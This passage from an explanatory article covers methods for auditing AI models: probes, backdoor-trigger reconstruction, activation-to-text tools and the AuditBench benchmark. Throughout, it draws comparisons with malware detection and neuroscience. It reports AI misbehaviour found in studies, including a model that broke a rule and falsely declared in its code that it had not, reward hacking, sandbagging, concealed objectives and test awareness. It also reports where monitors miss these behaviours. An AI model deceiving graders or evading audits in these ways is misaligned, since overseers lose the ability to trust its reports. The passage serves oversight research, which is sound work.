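3. It removes general-purpose code that would also match unrelated programs. It recognises some of this code because parts of the malware that did not show the behaviour ran it too.
4. It adds instructions that the program cannot run without also running some of the selected code. These may include branches that did not run in the sandbox, such as error handling.
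5. It stores the structure of the selected code as a set of fingerprints. Each fingerprint covers ten connected basic blocks and records what kinds of instruction they contain and how the program can jump between them.
6. It searches the unpacked code of other samples for the same fingerprints. One match is enough for it to report the behaviour.

One bot, for example, has a "sniff" command that makes it read network traffic and save any packet containing the word "password". The system starts from the calls that open and read the network connection, and traces from them to the instructions that inspect each packet. It removes the function that searches for the word, because any program might use that function. It adds the line that writes "Got a password!" to a file, because the bot cannot reach this line without first opening the connection. It includes nothing beyond the code for this command,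 because the bot can carry out its other commands without running that code.

### What the search found and missed

Milani Comparetti and colleagues built ten genotype models from four malware samples. Six came from a single bot, and the researchers had the source code of 207 other bots to check them against. They compared the matches with the results of MOSS, a tool universities use to detect copied student programs. In five cases REANIMATOR reported a match where MOSS found little similarity, and all five matches were correct. In 27 cases MOSS found strong similarity and REANIMATOR reported no match, but in 13 of these the compiled program did not contain the code, which leaves 14 real misses. None of the ten models matched any of 1,949 Windows system files. The test on the bots was fairly easy, because many of the 207 were variants of the one that supplied the six models.

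The researchers then searched 14,761 programs that had behaved like bots in the sandbox, using the same six models.

| Behaviour | Samples seen doing it in the sandbox | Samples with matching code | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a back door | 2,854 | 1,061 | 543 |
| Sending spam | 207 | 613 | 0 |
| Sniffing network traffic | 163 | 474 | 0 |
| Killing another program | 4 | 462 | 0 |
| Flooding a target with traffic | 0 | 513 | 0 |
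| Logging keystrokes | 0 | 413 | 0 |

The search revealed hundreds of abilities that the sandbox had missed, taking about a quarter of a second per program. But it failed to match any of the 163 samples that had sniffed traffic in the sandbox. For back doors, it found 518 samples that the sandbox had missed, but missed 2,311 that the sandbox had found. Programmers can implement one behaviour in many ways, and each genotype model describes only one of them. A failure to match is therefore weak evidence that a program lacks an ability. A match is much better evidence that the code is there, although it doesn't identify an input that would make the code run.

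The search can miss a program built from identical source code if it was compiled with a different compiler. The researchers recompiled ten bots with other versions of the original compiler, and every model still matched all ten. When they used an Intel compiler, five of the six models matched none.

REANIMATOR also can't search for a behaviour until that behaviour has been observed once. If every copy of a virus is set to act on the same future date, there is no observed action to trace. Milani Comparetti and colleagues suggest using multi-path exploration to force the behaviour in one sample, then searching for its code in the rest. One run of this slow method would then help analyse many programs.

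### Comparing one version with the next

Lindorfer, Di Federico and colleagues (2012), in *Lines of Malicious Code*, used the same kind of fingerprint to follow malware as its authors updated it. They ran 16 samples from 11 families for 15 minutes about once a day, over periods of one to three months, and let the samples download new versions of themselves. This produced 381 distinct programs. Their system, BEAGLE, measured the similarity of two versions as

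$$J = \frac{|S|}{|S| + |A| + |R|},$$

where $S$ is the set of basic blocks that the versions share, $A$ the blocks that the new version adds and $R$ the blocks that it removes.

Consecutive versions shared 66% to 95% of their code on average, depending on the family, so an analyst could concentrate on the rest. BEAGLE also linked code to observed behaviour and tracked each component separately, even in runs where that component stayed dormant. In one sample of the ZeuS banking trojan, the code barely changed overall, but the parts that handled web requests and injected downloaded code into other programs changed a lot towards the end.

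BEAGLE cannot explain what a change does, so a human analyst still has to. It also could not label most of the code. The parts responsible for any observed behaviour made up between 2% and 32% of each program on average.

Model auditors can make a similar comparison when a developer fine-tunes a model, which means training it further on a narrower set of data. Fine-tuning can change every weight slightly, so it leaves no list of added and removed blocks. But the two versions have the same layers and mostly the same internal directions, so an auditor can give both the same text and subtract their activations:

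$$\delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(a_{\text{after}}(x_i) - a_{\text{before}}(x_i)\right).$$

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) did this in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, using the first few fragments of random texts unrelated to the fine-tuning. When they steered the fine-tuned model along $\delta$, it wrote text that resembled its fine-tuning data in format and subject. An AI agent that could use these differences identified the subject of the training much better than agents that could only prompt the model. An auditor can therefore use this method to find what ordinary questions often miss, without having to guess the subject first.

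However, Minder and colleagues suspect that the traces come from overfitting. Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data largely removed them. Developers usually train commercial models on a broad mixture, so auditors should expect fainter traces in these models than in models with one planted behaviour. The comparison also requires the earlier version of the model, which outside auditors may not have, and cannot reveal anything that was already in that version.

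### Probes for known behaviour

The closest counterpart of a genotype model is a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations. Researchers record activations while a model does something, such as lying, and while it does not. They then fit a direction $w$ and a constant $b$ so that

$$P(\text{behaviour}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot a + b)}}$$

is high for the first set of activations and low for the second. They can then apply the probe to other conversations, including ones where the output looks harmless.

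Probes have a serious disadvantage compared with code matching, because activations exist only while a model processes a particular input, whereas malware code is in the file whether or not it runs. A probe can therefore catch a model that conceals something during a test, but it will probably miss a behaviour whose trigger the test doesn't include.

Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. The company built probes that detect this signal using little enough compute to monitor models as they work. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in the result. The signal could be useful for monitoring even if "know" is too strong a word.

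In Taylor and colleagues' sandbagging game, activation measurements pointed to the sandbagger that behavioural tests had cleared, but they also raised false alarms about an honest model. The risk of such false alarms is greater when researchers stage the examples. Real cases of serious deception are rare, so they often write scenarios that provoke it or tell a model to deceive. If all the deceptive examples come from contrived stories and all the honest ones from ordinary chat, a probe can separate them by detecting the contrivance. It would then score well on similar examples and fail on real deception. REANIMATOR's third step, removing whatever also appears when the behaviour is absent, suggests a remedy. For a probe, that means including contrived scenarios in which the model is honest and, where possible, deceptive answers from ordinary use.

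Some security researchers want to share detectors for models the way they share descriptions of malware. SC Media's *New AI security approach analyzes model internals* (2026) describes GAVEL, a research project that replaces broad labels such as "cybercrime" with smaller elements such as "create content" and "personal information". A logical rule combines several elements to recognise an activity such as a phishing attack. The researchers hope to build an open collection of rules like those for Snort and YARA, which security teams use to recognise attacks and malware.

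Rules for malware are easy to share because malware authors reuse code. Fine-tuned versions of one base model also have much in common, so a probe made for one version has a reasonable chance of working on another, although an auditor should check. Models that developers trained separately share far less. They may represent the same idea along different directions, and their lists of activations may differ in length. The direction $w$ from one model is then useless in the other, much as the fingerprints failed after a change of compiler. Two laboratories could share a rule about phishing, but each would probably have to train its own detectors for the rule's elements.

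### Reconstructing a trigger

Researchers call a hidden behaviour with a planted trigger a backdoor. If an auditor does not know the trigger, one option is to search for an input that would act as one. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019) did this for image classifiers in *Neural Cleanse*. For each label $y$ that the network $f$ can give, they looked for the smallest patch that makes images of every kind receive that label:

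$$\min_{m,\,\Delta}\; \sum_{x} \ell\big(y,\, f((1-m)\cdot x + m \cdot \Delta)\big) + \lambda \lVert m \rVert_1 .$$

Here $m$ marks which pixels the patch covers, $\Delta$ is the patch's content, $\ell$ measures how far the network's output is from the label $y$, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for a large patch. For an ordinary label, the patch has to be large enough to overwhelm the rest of the image, but a small patch is enough for a backdoored label because the network already has a shortcut to it. A label with an unusually small patch is therefore suspicious, even if no test image triggered the backdoor.

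The search is harder in a language model. An image patch can be improved gradually because its pixels can change by tiny amounts, but a phrase changes by a whole fragment of text at a time. A classifier also has a fixed list of labels to try, while a language model's harmful output could be almost any text.

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that narrows the search for backdoor triggers. Models with backdoors tend to memorise the training examples that planted the backdoor, and suitable prompts can make them repeat parts of those examples. The scanner collects this leaked text and looks for phrases that have a characteristic effect on the model's attention heads and outputs. It recovered working triggers from several kinds of model without any information about the trigger or the behaviour it causes.

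The method works only if somebody planted the trigger as text. If a model behaves differently whenever a situation seems like a test, there may be no phrase to recover. This kind of trigger probably matters more to auditors of ordinary models, since usually nobody has planted anything in them.

### Turning activations into text

Auditors using probes and trigger searches have to specify at least roughly what they are looking for, while other tools report whatever they detect. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, present an improved version of a "lens", a fixed calculation that reads out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. Their version recovered the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than earlier lenses, though they describe the work as preliminary.

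Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, went further and trained models to write whole paragraphs about activations. Their method uses two modified copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives the activations from one position in a text and describes them in words. The reconstructor sees only the description and tries to recover the original numbers. Training rewards descriptions that make the recovery accurate. If $h$ is the original list of numbers, $\hat{h}$ the recovered one and $\bar{h}$ the average over many texts, the score is

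$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}.$$

A score of 0 means the recovery is no better than always guessing the average, and a score of 1 means it is perfect. The trained pairs scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

A description can score well without being true or even readable, so the two copies could in principle develop a private code. To keep the text readable, the researchers first trained both copies on ordinary summaries. They later checked for a code by paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French, which hardly reduced the accuracy of the recovery.

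The tool has found reasoning and causes of behaviour that the models' outputs did not reveal. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. Testers could see this but not the cause. The tool's descriptions showed that the model was representing the user as a Russian speaker long before it answered, and before any plausible clue appeared in the text. This led the researchers to faulty training data that paired questions translated into English with answers still in the original language.

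In another case, Claude Mythos Preview had instructions not to use macros, a kind of programming shortcut. It used one anyway and added a line to its code declaring that it had not. It did not explain why in its written output, but the descriptions referred to misleading a grader.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also looked for unspoken awareness of being tested. They took 50 random positions in each transcript and flagged the transcript if the description of any of them referred to a test. They flagged 4% of a sample of real coding sessions. The rate was above 5% on 10 of 16 tests, and on seven of those ten the model never wrote that it might be in a test. They caution that the rates are useful for comparing tests but do not measure how strongly a model suspects it is being tested.

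One test used a model that Marks and colleagues had trained to conceal an objective, so the right answer was known. The model's training included documents about an invented Oxford study of 52 biases in reward models, which score answers during training. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of these biases and hide that it was doing so. For example, it might add chocolate to a recipe because, according to the invented study, reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate. An auditing agent could find the odd recipe by testing, then read descriptions of the model's activations that linked the chocolate to known reward-model biases. Some descriptions named the study even when the prompt was a general question about hidden goals. Activations can therefore contain information about an objective that is absent from the current answer, which partly gets around the problem of the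 missing trigger.

### When the description is wrong

The verbaliser's output contains fabricated claims. For a passage about Korean historical records, it wrongly stated that the text named a particular chronicle. False claims remained common throughout training. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several positions were more likely to be true. The researchers could check claims about the text, but not claims about what the model intended, which auditors care about most.

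The tool also misses some suspicion that the model expresses in writing. In one test, Opus 4.6 had the opportunity to blackmail an engineer and sometimes wrote that the situation looked like a test. The tool's descriptions showed this less often than a simple reading of the output did. One reason is that 50 positions are a small sample of a long answer, but even the descriptions of positions next to the written suspicion did not mention it.

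With the concealed objective, the result depended on which layer the descriptions came from. Descriptions from just before the middle of the network mentioned reward-model bias, while those from two-thirds of the way through mentioned only individual habits. An auditor of an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to read. The descriptions helped agents find the reason behind the model's odd habits, but not significantly more of the habits themselves.

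An auditor can train a similar tool, called an activation oracle, to answer specific questions about an activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question could raise or lower their oracles' scores by 10%. They trust the unprompted descriptions more, because an oracle can make up a plausible answer from hints in the question. If an auditor asks whether the model thinks the user is Russian, for example, the oracle may guess yes.

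The researchers therefore take hypotheses from the descriptions and test them in other ways. When Opus 4.6 ignored a calculator rigged to return a wrong answer, the descriptions suggested that the model had already worked out the right answer. An attribution graph supported this. In other experiments, the researchers edited a description, converted it back into activations and steered the model with the difference. Changing "rabbit" to "mouse" changed the end of a rhyme about half the time. This shows that the description captured something the model was using, though only for a simple behaviour.

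### What the laboratories now expect from these methods

Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to explain neural networks completely by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains why the team has turned to safety work that should produce benefits within 18 months. The team has found it difficult to explain a model's mechanisms completely, but is making progress on translating internal activity into text. Tools that do this now underlie monitors that Anthropic runs in production, but the team does not consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

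Lindsey's reason for using them anyway is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, so auditors who rely on written reasoning may see less and less. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe it as a move from ambitious reverse engineering towards solving practical problems directly.

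The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has a more ambitious plan, which Winer (2026) describes in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*. The plan is to follow how structure forms in a model during training, then use that structure to estimate how often the model would fail catastrophically. The estimate would not require observing any failures, whereas REANIMATOR and probes both have to start from an example. ARC has not yet built such an estimator for a large model, and Winer presents the plan as a hope.

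## How can anyone tell whether an auditing method works?

Probes, ablations, judges that read transcripts, and tools that describe a model's activations in fluent English can all be wrong. The most direct way to learn how often a method goes wrong is to try it on a system that somebody already understands. Biologists and neuroscientists have done this with machines that engineers designed, once in a thought experiment and once in a detailed simulation.

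### A radio and a games console

In *Can a biologist fix a radio?*, Lazebnik (2002) imagined how biologists would repair an old transistor radio with about a hundred components. At the start, they know only that it should play music. They buy many identical working radios, sort the parts by shape and colour, and remove them one at a time. When somebody removes a wire, the music stops. The wire is the only link between the aerial and the rest of the radio, so they name the aerial the Most Important Component. Another laboratory shows that the radio can play without the aerial but not without a graphite object. The argument continues until somebody finds a switch that determines whether the radio needs the aerial or the graphite object.

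These experiments give correct results, but they help repair the radio only if a single part has visibly failed. If several adjustable parts are out of tune, neither their appearance nor their connections will reveal it. An engineer could fix the radio with a circuit diagram, which gives the electrical value of each part in a notation that every engineer reads the same way. Lazebnik concluded that biologists lacked a comparable language. Nobody carried out the experiments, so the story shows one way to fail, but not how common it is.

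Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, did this in practice with the MOS 6502, a processor design used in the Apple I computer and an early Atari games console. Engineers had already photographed the chip and reconstructed its wiring, so Jonas and Kording could simulate it, record all 3,510 transistors and disable any of them. They had the simulated chip start three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and studied it with standard neuroscience methods.

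To imitate brain damage, Jonas and Kording forced one transistor at a time to stay on and checked whether each of three games still drew its first picture. Forcing a transistor on made no difference in 1,565 cases, stopped all three games in 1,560, and stopped only one game in 186. It would be a mistake to call any of those 186 "Donkey Kong transistors", because each does a simple job, such as forming part of a circuit that adds numbers, and has no special connection with any game. Jonas and Kording doubted that the list of single-game transistors would hold for a fourth game. It might also have changed if they had forced the transistors off, just as the result of an ablation depends on the replacement value.

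Their other methods had similar problems. The activity of some transistors closely followed the brightness of the last pixel displayed, although none of the five the researchers examined was directly involved in setting it. A statistical method for tracing influence between regions correctly found that the chip's registers affect its accumulator, where it keeps results, but in one game it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers. Another method reduced the activity of the whole chip to six patterns, some of which matched the chip's clock and its signal for reading and writing memory. Knowing about these signals does not explain how the chip fetches, decodes and carries out an instruction.

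Jonas and Kording had perfect recordings of every transistor, so they could not blame missing data. They thought that better control of the chip's task would have helped. If the chip had repeated a single arithmetic operation, disabling transistors might have revealed the circuit that performs it. Researchers who study language models already control the task in this way when they patch activations between two prompts that differ in one word.

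### Is a chip a fair test?

The differences between the chip and a brain weaken the comparison. A commenter on Slashdot quotes Gaël Varoquaux, a machine-learning specialist, as saying that this chip is about as different from a brain as it could be. Jonas and Kording themselves note that brains are noisier, slower and far more parallel, and that nobody designed them. But they reply that brains, like the chip, have modules and rhythms, and that they see little reason to expect the same methods to work better on a brain.

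That reply is reasonable but inconclusive, because the two kinds of system may respond differently to damage. About 44% of the chip's transistors were necessary for all three games, whereas fewer than one in five yeast genes are essential for growth in rich medium. A method that removes parts one at a time could easily work better in one system than in the other.

*Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (Lindsay, 2022) proposed neural networks as a better test. Like brains, they consist of many simple units that combine weighted inputs, and they learn their abilities. As with the chip, researchers can measure or change anything in them. Lindsay argues that the test system need not work the way a brain does, as long as it meets the assumptions built into the method. The difference between networks and brains hardly matters to somebody auditing AI models, because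 a neural network is what they want to understand.

Such tests have weakened the assumption, long held by neuroscientists, that a neuron that responds strongly and selectively to something is important for processing it. In artificial networks, researchers found that this selectivity mattered much less than expected, and that highly selective units could even be associated with worse performance. An auditor who picks features by how strongly they respond could make the same mistake.

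Lindsay also sees a danger in testing methods on systems with known answers. A researcher who knows the answer may be guided by that knowledge and credit the method. Simple test systems also favour methods that find the kinds of mechanism people already expect. Lindsay instead proposes using the method on a network that nobody understands, forming a hypothesis from the output, and running a new experiment that could prove the hypothesis wrong. The experiment that changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in a description of a model's activations followed this approach. But a successful prediction doesn't show how much the method missed, because counting misses requires knowing what was there to find.

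### The best method depends on the organism

Systems biologists have organised large contests to score their methods against known answers. *Wisdom of crowds for robust gene network inference* (Marbach, Costello and colleagues, 2012) describes one of these, DREAM5, which compared 35 methods for working out which genes regulate which. The contestants received measurements of gene activity under hundreds of conditions and had to rank the likely connections. The organisers hid the identities of the genes and organisms so that nobody could look up the answers.

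The organisers scored the rankings on the bacterium *E. coli*, baker's yeast and a simulated network, and no method was best on all three. The two methods with the highest overall scores came top only on *E. coli*. A method's type was also a poor predictor of its score. Several teams used the same statistical technique but got very different results because they resampled the data differently.

All the methods performed worse on yeast. Most of them rely on the assumption that when a regulating gene becomes more active, the activity of its targets changes with it. Marbach and colleagues found that this was true in *E. coli* but not in yeast, where much of the regulation happens at later stages. The yeast data also included fewer experiments that altered a particular regulator (3 of 537 measurements, compared with 67 of 806 for *E. coli*). Methods that used such experiments were better at finding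 the targets of the altered genes.

The most reliable approach was to pool everybody's answers. If method $m$ gives a connection $e$ the rank $r_{e,m}$, and there are $M$ methods, its pooled rank comes from the average

$$\bar{r}_e = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} r_{e,m}.$$

A connection that three methods rank 10th, 20th and 300th has an average rank of 110, which puts it ahead of one ranked 1st, 400th and 500th. The pooled list came first on the simulated network, third on *E. coli* and sixth on yeast, which gave it by far the best overall score. Some single methods beat it on particular networks, but nobody could have known in advance which would do so on a new organism. Pooling worked better when the methods were of different types, because methods of the same type tended to make the same mistakes.

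The researchers then tested 53 new predictions for *E. coli* in the laboratory. They switched on each regulator with a chemical and measured its predicted targets, both in normal bacteria and in bacteria without the regulator. They counted a prediction as confirmed if the target responded clearly more in the normal bacteria, and they confirmed 23. The results varied widely between regulators. For one regulator, 10 of 12 predictions were confirmed. No predictions were confirmed for the regulator that controls the breakdown of the sugar rhamnose, and the original measurements had not tested bacteria on rhamnose.

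### How a test can flatter a detector

The DREAM5 organisers took care to keep the answers from the contestants. Information from the test data often leaks into the training data for malware detectors, and Pendlebury and colleagues warned in 2019 that carelessly splitting data between training and testing inflates the detectors' scores.

Suppose a researcher collects malware over three years, shuffles the files, trains a detector on most of them and tests it on the rest. The detector may then be trained on the June version of a program and tested on the May version. Lindorfer and colleagues found that successive versions share most of their code. In real use, a detector can't be trained on malware that hasn't appeared yet. It is fairer to train the detector on files from before a certain date and test it only on later ones.

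The mix of files matters as well. Let $\pi$ be the share of files that are malicious, $r$ the share of those that the detector catches, and $f$ the share of harmless files that it wrongly flags. The proportion of its alarms that are correct is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}.$$

A detector that catches 95% of malware and wrongly flags 1% of harmless files looks excellent on a test set that is half malware, where 99% of its alarms are correct. If only one file in a hundred is malicious, just 49% of its alarms are correct.

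The two groups can also differ in some irrelevant way. In Küchler and colleagues' collection, the harmless programs were older than the malicious ones, so a classifier could have used signs of age to tell them apart. This matters little for their conclusion about run length, because they compared scores on the same files. It would matter more for a claim about how well the classifier works on other files.

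All of this applies to detectors for AI models. A deception probe can score too high if researchers split prompts written from one template between the training and test sets. If most models are honest, even a small false alarm rate can cause a detector to flag more honest models than dishonest ones.

### Hiding something for auditors to find

Researchers can score an audit of a language model by planting a behaviour and checking whether the auditors find it. In an early test of this kind, in 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to conceal an objective. Four teams of people investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it. This showed that auditors could succeed, but one model and four teams are too few to compare methods. People also cannot repeat the test once they know the answer. Another research group later replaced the human auditors with AI agents, which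 can start afresh each time, but still used only that one model.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) created 56 models for such agents to investigate. They made each one by training Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, to play an invented assistant called PRISM-4 with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in many conversations. Others appear only in particular situations. One model favours Russia's interests when discussing policy, and another gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic.

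The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 conversations in which the assistant displayed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. They trained others on 40,000 invented documents in which evaluators described observing the behaviour in PRISM-4. Many of the resulting models disclosed the behaviour when asked, so the researchers also trained them to conceal it, again in two ways. The gentler training used answers rewritten to reveal nothing. The tougher training also used the original disclosures as examples of what to avoid. Combining 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two kinds of concealment training produced 56 models.

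The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model and change the model's instructions, and in most runs it also had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens (fragments of text), it had to give ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and another model judged whether any was right. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on every model with each of 13 set-ups, for a total of 11,648 runs.

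| What the agent had | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's turn, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Any of the same three tools without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The helper made up to 100 varied prompts at a time, ran them all and gave the agent the results. Without the helper, tools that gave the same access to the model were no better than ordinary chat. The Petri result is specific to the scenarios that come with the tool, many of which concern opportunities for sabotage. Agents with Petri's transcripts identified some behaviours more often than agents with chat alone, such as a tendency to defer to mistaken users (41 of 64 runs, compared with 17), but they identified a strong concern for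 animal welfare less often (37 runs, compared with 60).

### A tool that helps with one model and hurts with another

The success rates in the table are averages over very different models. Across all the set-ups, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models that had learned from documents and received the gentler secrecy training, but in 22.2% of runs on models that had learned from conversations and received the tougher training. On that harder group, nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

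The five white-box tools included two kinds of steering and three ways of reading activations. With the gentler secrecy training, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on documents, and left it at about 34% on models trained on conversations. With the tougher training, they did worse than chat by 3.5 points on the document-trained models and 3.8 points on the conversation-trained ones. Testing only the easiest group or only the hardest would therefore have led a researcher to opposite conclusions about whether looking inside a model helps.

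A tool can make a large difference in individual cases. One of the document-trained models was sceptical of AI regulation whenever it discussed specific laws. The agent identified this in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into recognisable features. The features concerned AI governance and criticism of government, which led the agent to ask about policy. But the agent succeeded more often with other tools, in 14 runs with an activation oracle and in 15 with each of two black-box tools that used a helper.

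This example needs some caution because the researchers had used the same model to develop their tools. They tuned the tools on 12 of the models, covering six behaviours, and the published results include those behaviours. This is a mild form of the leak between training and test data that inflates scores for malware detectors. However, it cannot fully explain the gains from white-box tools, because half of the 12 models had been trained on conversations, and the tools did not help on that group.

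Each tool had 896 runs, but the results are also less precise than that number suggests, because the runs covered only 14 behaviours and 56 models, all built from one original model. Sixteen runs on one model show how consistently the agent solves that case, but not how it would do on another, just as repeating an experiment with one CRISPR guide reveals nothing about a different guide. The difference between 34.5% and 35.5% is therefore meaningless, while the gap between 35.5% and 58.0% is probably real for models of this kind.

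The scoring also ignores false alarms. Every model in the collection has a planted behaviour and the agent knows this, so it isn't penalised for making wrong accusations alongside the right one. AuditBench therefore measures how well a tool helps an agent find a behaviour known to exist, whereas an auditor of a real model also has to decide whether there is anything to find. Taylor and colleagues' sandbagging game did include honest models, and its auditors at first suspected all of them.

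### From evidence to the right guess

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without an agent. They gave a tool's output to a judge that already knew the hidden behaviour, and asked whether the output pointed to that behaviour. Some tools that did well on this test did not help the agent, which the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap.

In two thirds of the runs in which the agent could have the model continue raw text, it never did. When it could write the beginning of the model's answer, it often chose words the model would probably have written anyway, which defeats the purpose. The helper model solved this problem by automatically producing many unusual prompts, which probably accounts for most of its benefit.

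A tool can also distract the agent from better ideas. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents with chat alone. Half of them used those questions to pursue ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, which agents with chat alone almost never raised. Steering towards honesty did more harm. The steered models often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent followed up the false confessions. The researchers used "honesty" as a label for the difference between a model's activations on one honest answer and on one dishonest answer. Adding that difference apparently made the models more willing to confess, truthfully or not.

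Even good evidence does not always lead to the right guess. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that only gave the expected answers to the tests. The sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which a person who knew the answer would recognise as a strong hint. The agent asked general questions about puzzles and code, and missed it. Another model became more cheerful as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the agent mistook it for sycophancy.

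People can also fail to act on good evidence, as the human auditors did when they cleared the sandbagger Cedar. To learn whether a tool is useful, a developer therefore has to give it to an investigator who does not know the answer. Haiku 4.5 is a small and now old model, and the researchers expect the gap to narrow as agents improve. That would change the ranking of the tools, perhaps favouring those whose output is harder to interpret.

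### Planted and natural behaviour

The main doubt about all these games is whether planted behaviours resemble those that develop on their own. Planted behaviours may be easier to find, because the clear traces that Minder and colleagues found come from narrow training and may be absent after months of varied training. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own models.

The results provide direct evidence that the method used to plant a behaviour can reveal the hidden behaviour. On models trained on documents, the tool that has a model continue raw text, used with the helper, succeeded in 86.6% of runs after the gentler secrecy training and 82.6% after the tougher version. The tool makes a model write documents, so it probably recovered some of the training material, which would not exist for a behaviour that nobody had described in writing. The gains were much smaller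 on models that had learned from conversations.

Planted behaviours may also be harder to find than ordinary ones. The researchers deliberately trained their models not to confess, which few developers would do by accident. In ordinary models, an unwanted behaviour may be easy to see for anyone who looks in the right place. The starting model can also have faults of its own, and an agent that reports one gets no credit even though the fault is real.

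Sheshadri and colleagues vary the planting method and distrust any tool that works with only one. Nobody knows which of their four groups of models is closest to a future model with a real hidden objective, so a tool that helps with all four is a safer choice than one that does very well with a single group. Even the leading tools look less impressive by that standard, because their advantage largely disappears on the hardest models. The four groups also share a base model and a style of training, so they are less varied than the organisms in DREAM5.

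Researchers can partly get around the problem by using natural faults that somebody has already explained, such as Claude Opus 4.6's habit of answering English questions in Russian. In that case, the faulty training data gave an independent check on the explanation. A collection of such cases would make a more realistic test than planted behaviours, but it would still be biased, because it could contain only faults that people had found and explained.

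### An outside check from biology

Some neural networks are trained on subjects where experiments can supply the answers. One example is Geneformer, a transformer trained on the gene activity of about 30 million cells. Researchers have treated its attention heads as a map of gene regulation, inferring that gene A may regulate gene B if the model attends strongly from A to B. CRISPR screens can check this inference, because they record which genes' activity changes after a biologist knocks down A.

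*Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (Kendiukhov, 2026) made this check with data from Replogle and colleagues' screen of leukaemia cells. For each of 280 knockdowns, it measured how often the attention scores ranked a gene that changed above one that did not. Guessing would give 0.5. Attention scored 0.704, and a simple correlation between the two genes' activity scored 0.703.

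A much cruder method did better than both, scoring 0.881. It ranked genes by how much their activity varies between cells, without considering which gene the biologists had knocked down. Some genes are evidently more likely to change after almost any disturbance. Combining several simple properties of this kind raised the score to 0.895, and adding the attention scores did not improve it. The attention scores had looked informative because they partly reflected general properties of each gene, so comparing them with chance was far too easy a test.

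Kendiukhov also ablated the 50 heads, out of the model's 324, whose attention best matched a database of known regulation. The score fell only from 0.704 to 0.701, which could easily be chance. Ablating 20 random heads reduced it to 0.697, a small but statistically reliable drop. A failed ablation can also leave the score almost unchanged, so Kendiukhov confirmed that disabling the top heads had substantially changed the numbers inside the model. The heads that best matched known regulation were therefore not the ones that mattered most for this task, although other heads may have made up for their loss.

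The CRISPR data can refute a claim about biology more easily than a claim about the model. If Geneformer never learned which genes regulate which, even a perfect account of its computation would fail the test. The knockdowns also change many genes indirectly, so a correct map of direct regulation would not predict all the changes. The attention patterns do contain some real structure, since early layers reflect which proteins bind to each other and late layers reflect known regulation.

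Results from another type of cell, taken from the retina, show how much the choice of comparison matters. Ranking genes by their variability alone scored 0.866, while attention scored 0.748 and correlation 0.658. A researcher who compared attention only with correlation would have found a large, statistically convincing advantage for attention, and might have concluded that the model had learned how genes regulate one another.

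## What can be concluded when an audit finds nothing?

When researchers plant behaviours in a model, they can measure how often an auditing method misses them. An auditor of an ordinary model doesn't know in advance what there is to find, and may finish with thousands of transcripts and no failures. That result can support a definite claim about how rare failures are, but only if the tests resemble real use and the procedure would have detected a failure.

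### The rule of three

Suppose a model fails in a share $p$ of real uses, and an auditor runs $n$ independent tests drawn from real use. The chance that all of them are clean is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean audit:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 in $3/n$ comes from the natural logarithm of 20, which is almost exactly 3. If the true rate were above $3/n$, an audit of $n$ tests would come out clean less than one time in twenty, so statisticians call $3/n$ a 95% upper bound. *R-BED* (2026) gives the exact number of clean tests needed for some common targets: 29 for a rate below one in 10, 299 for one in 100 and 2,995 for one in 1,000.

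After 10,000 tests without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 0.03%. Over a billion uses, the audit result is therefore consistent with anywhere from zero to about 300,000 failures.

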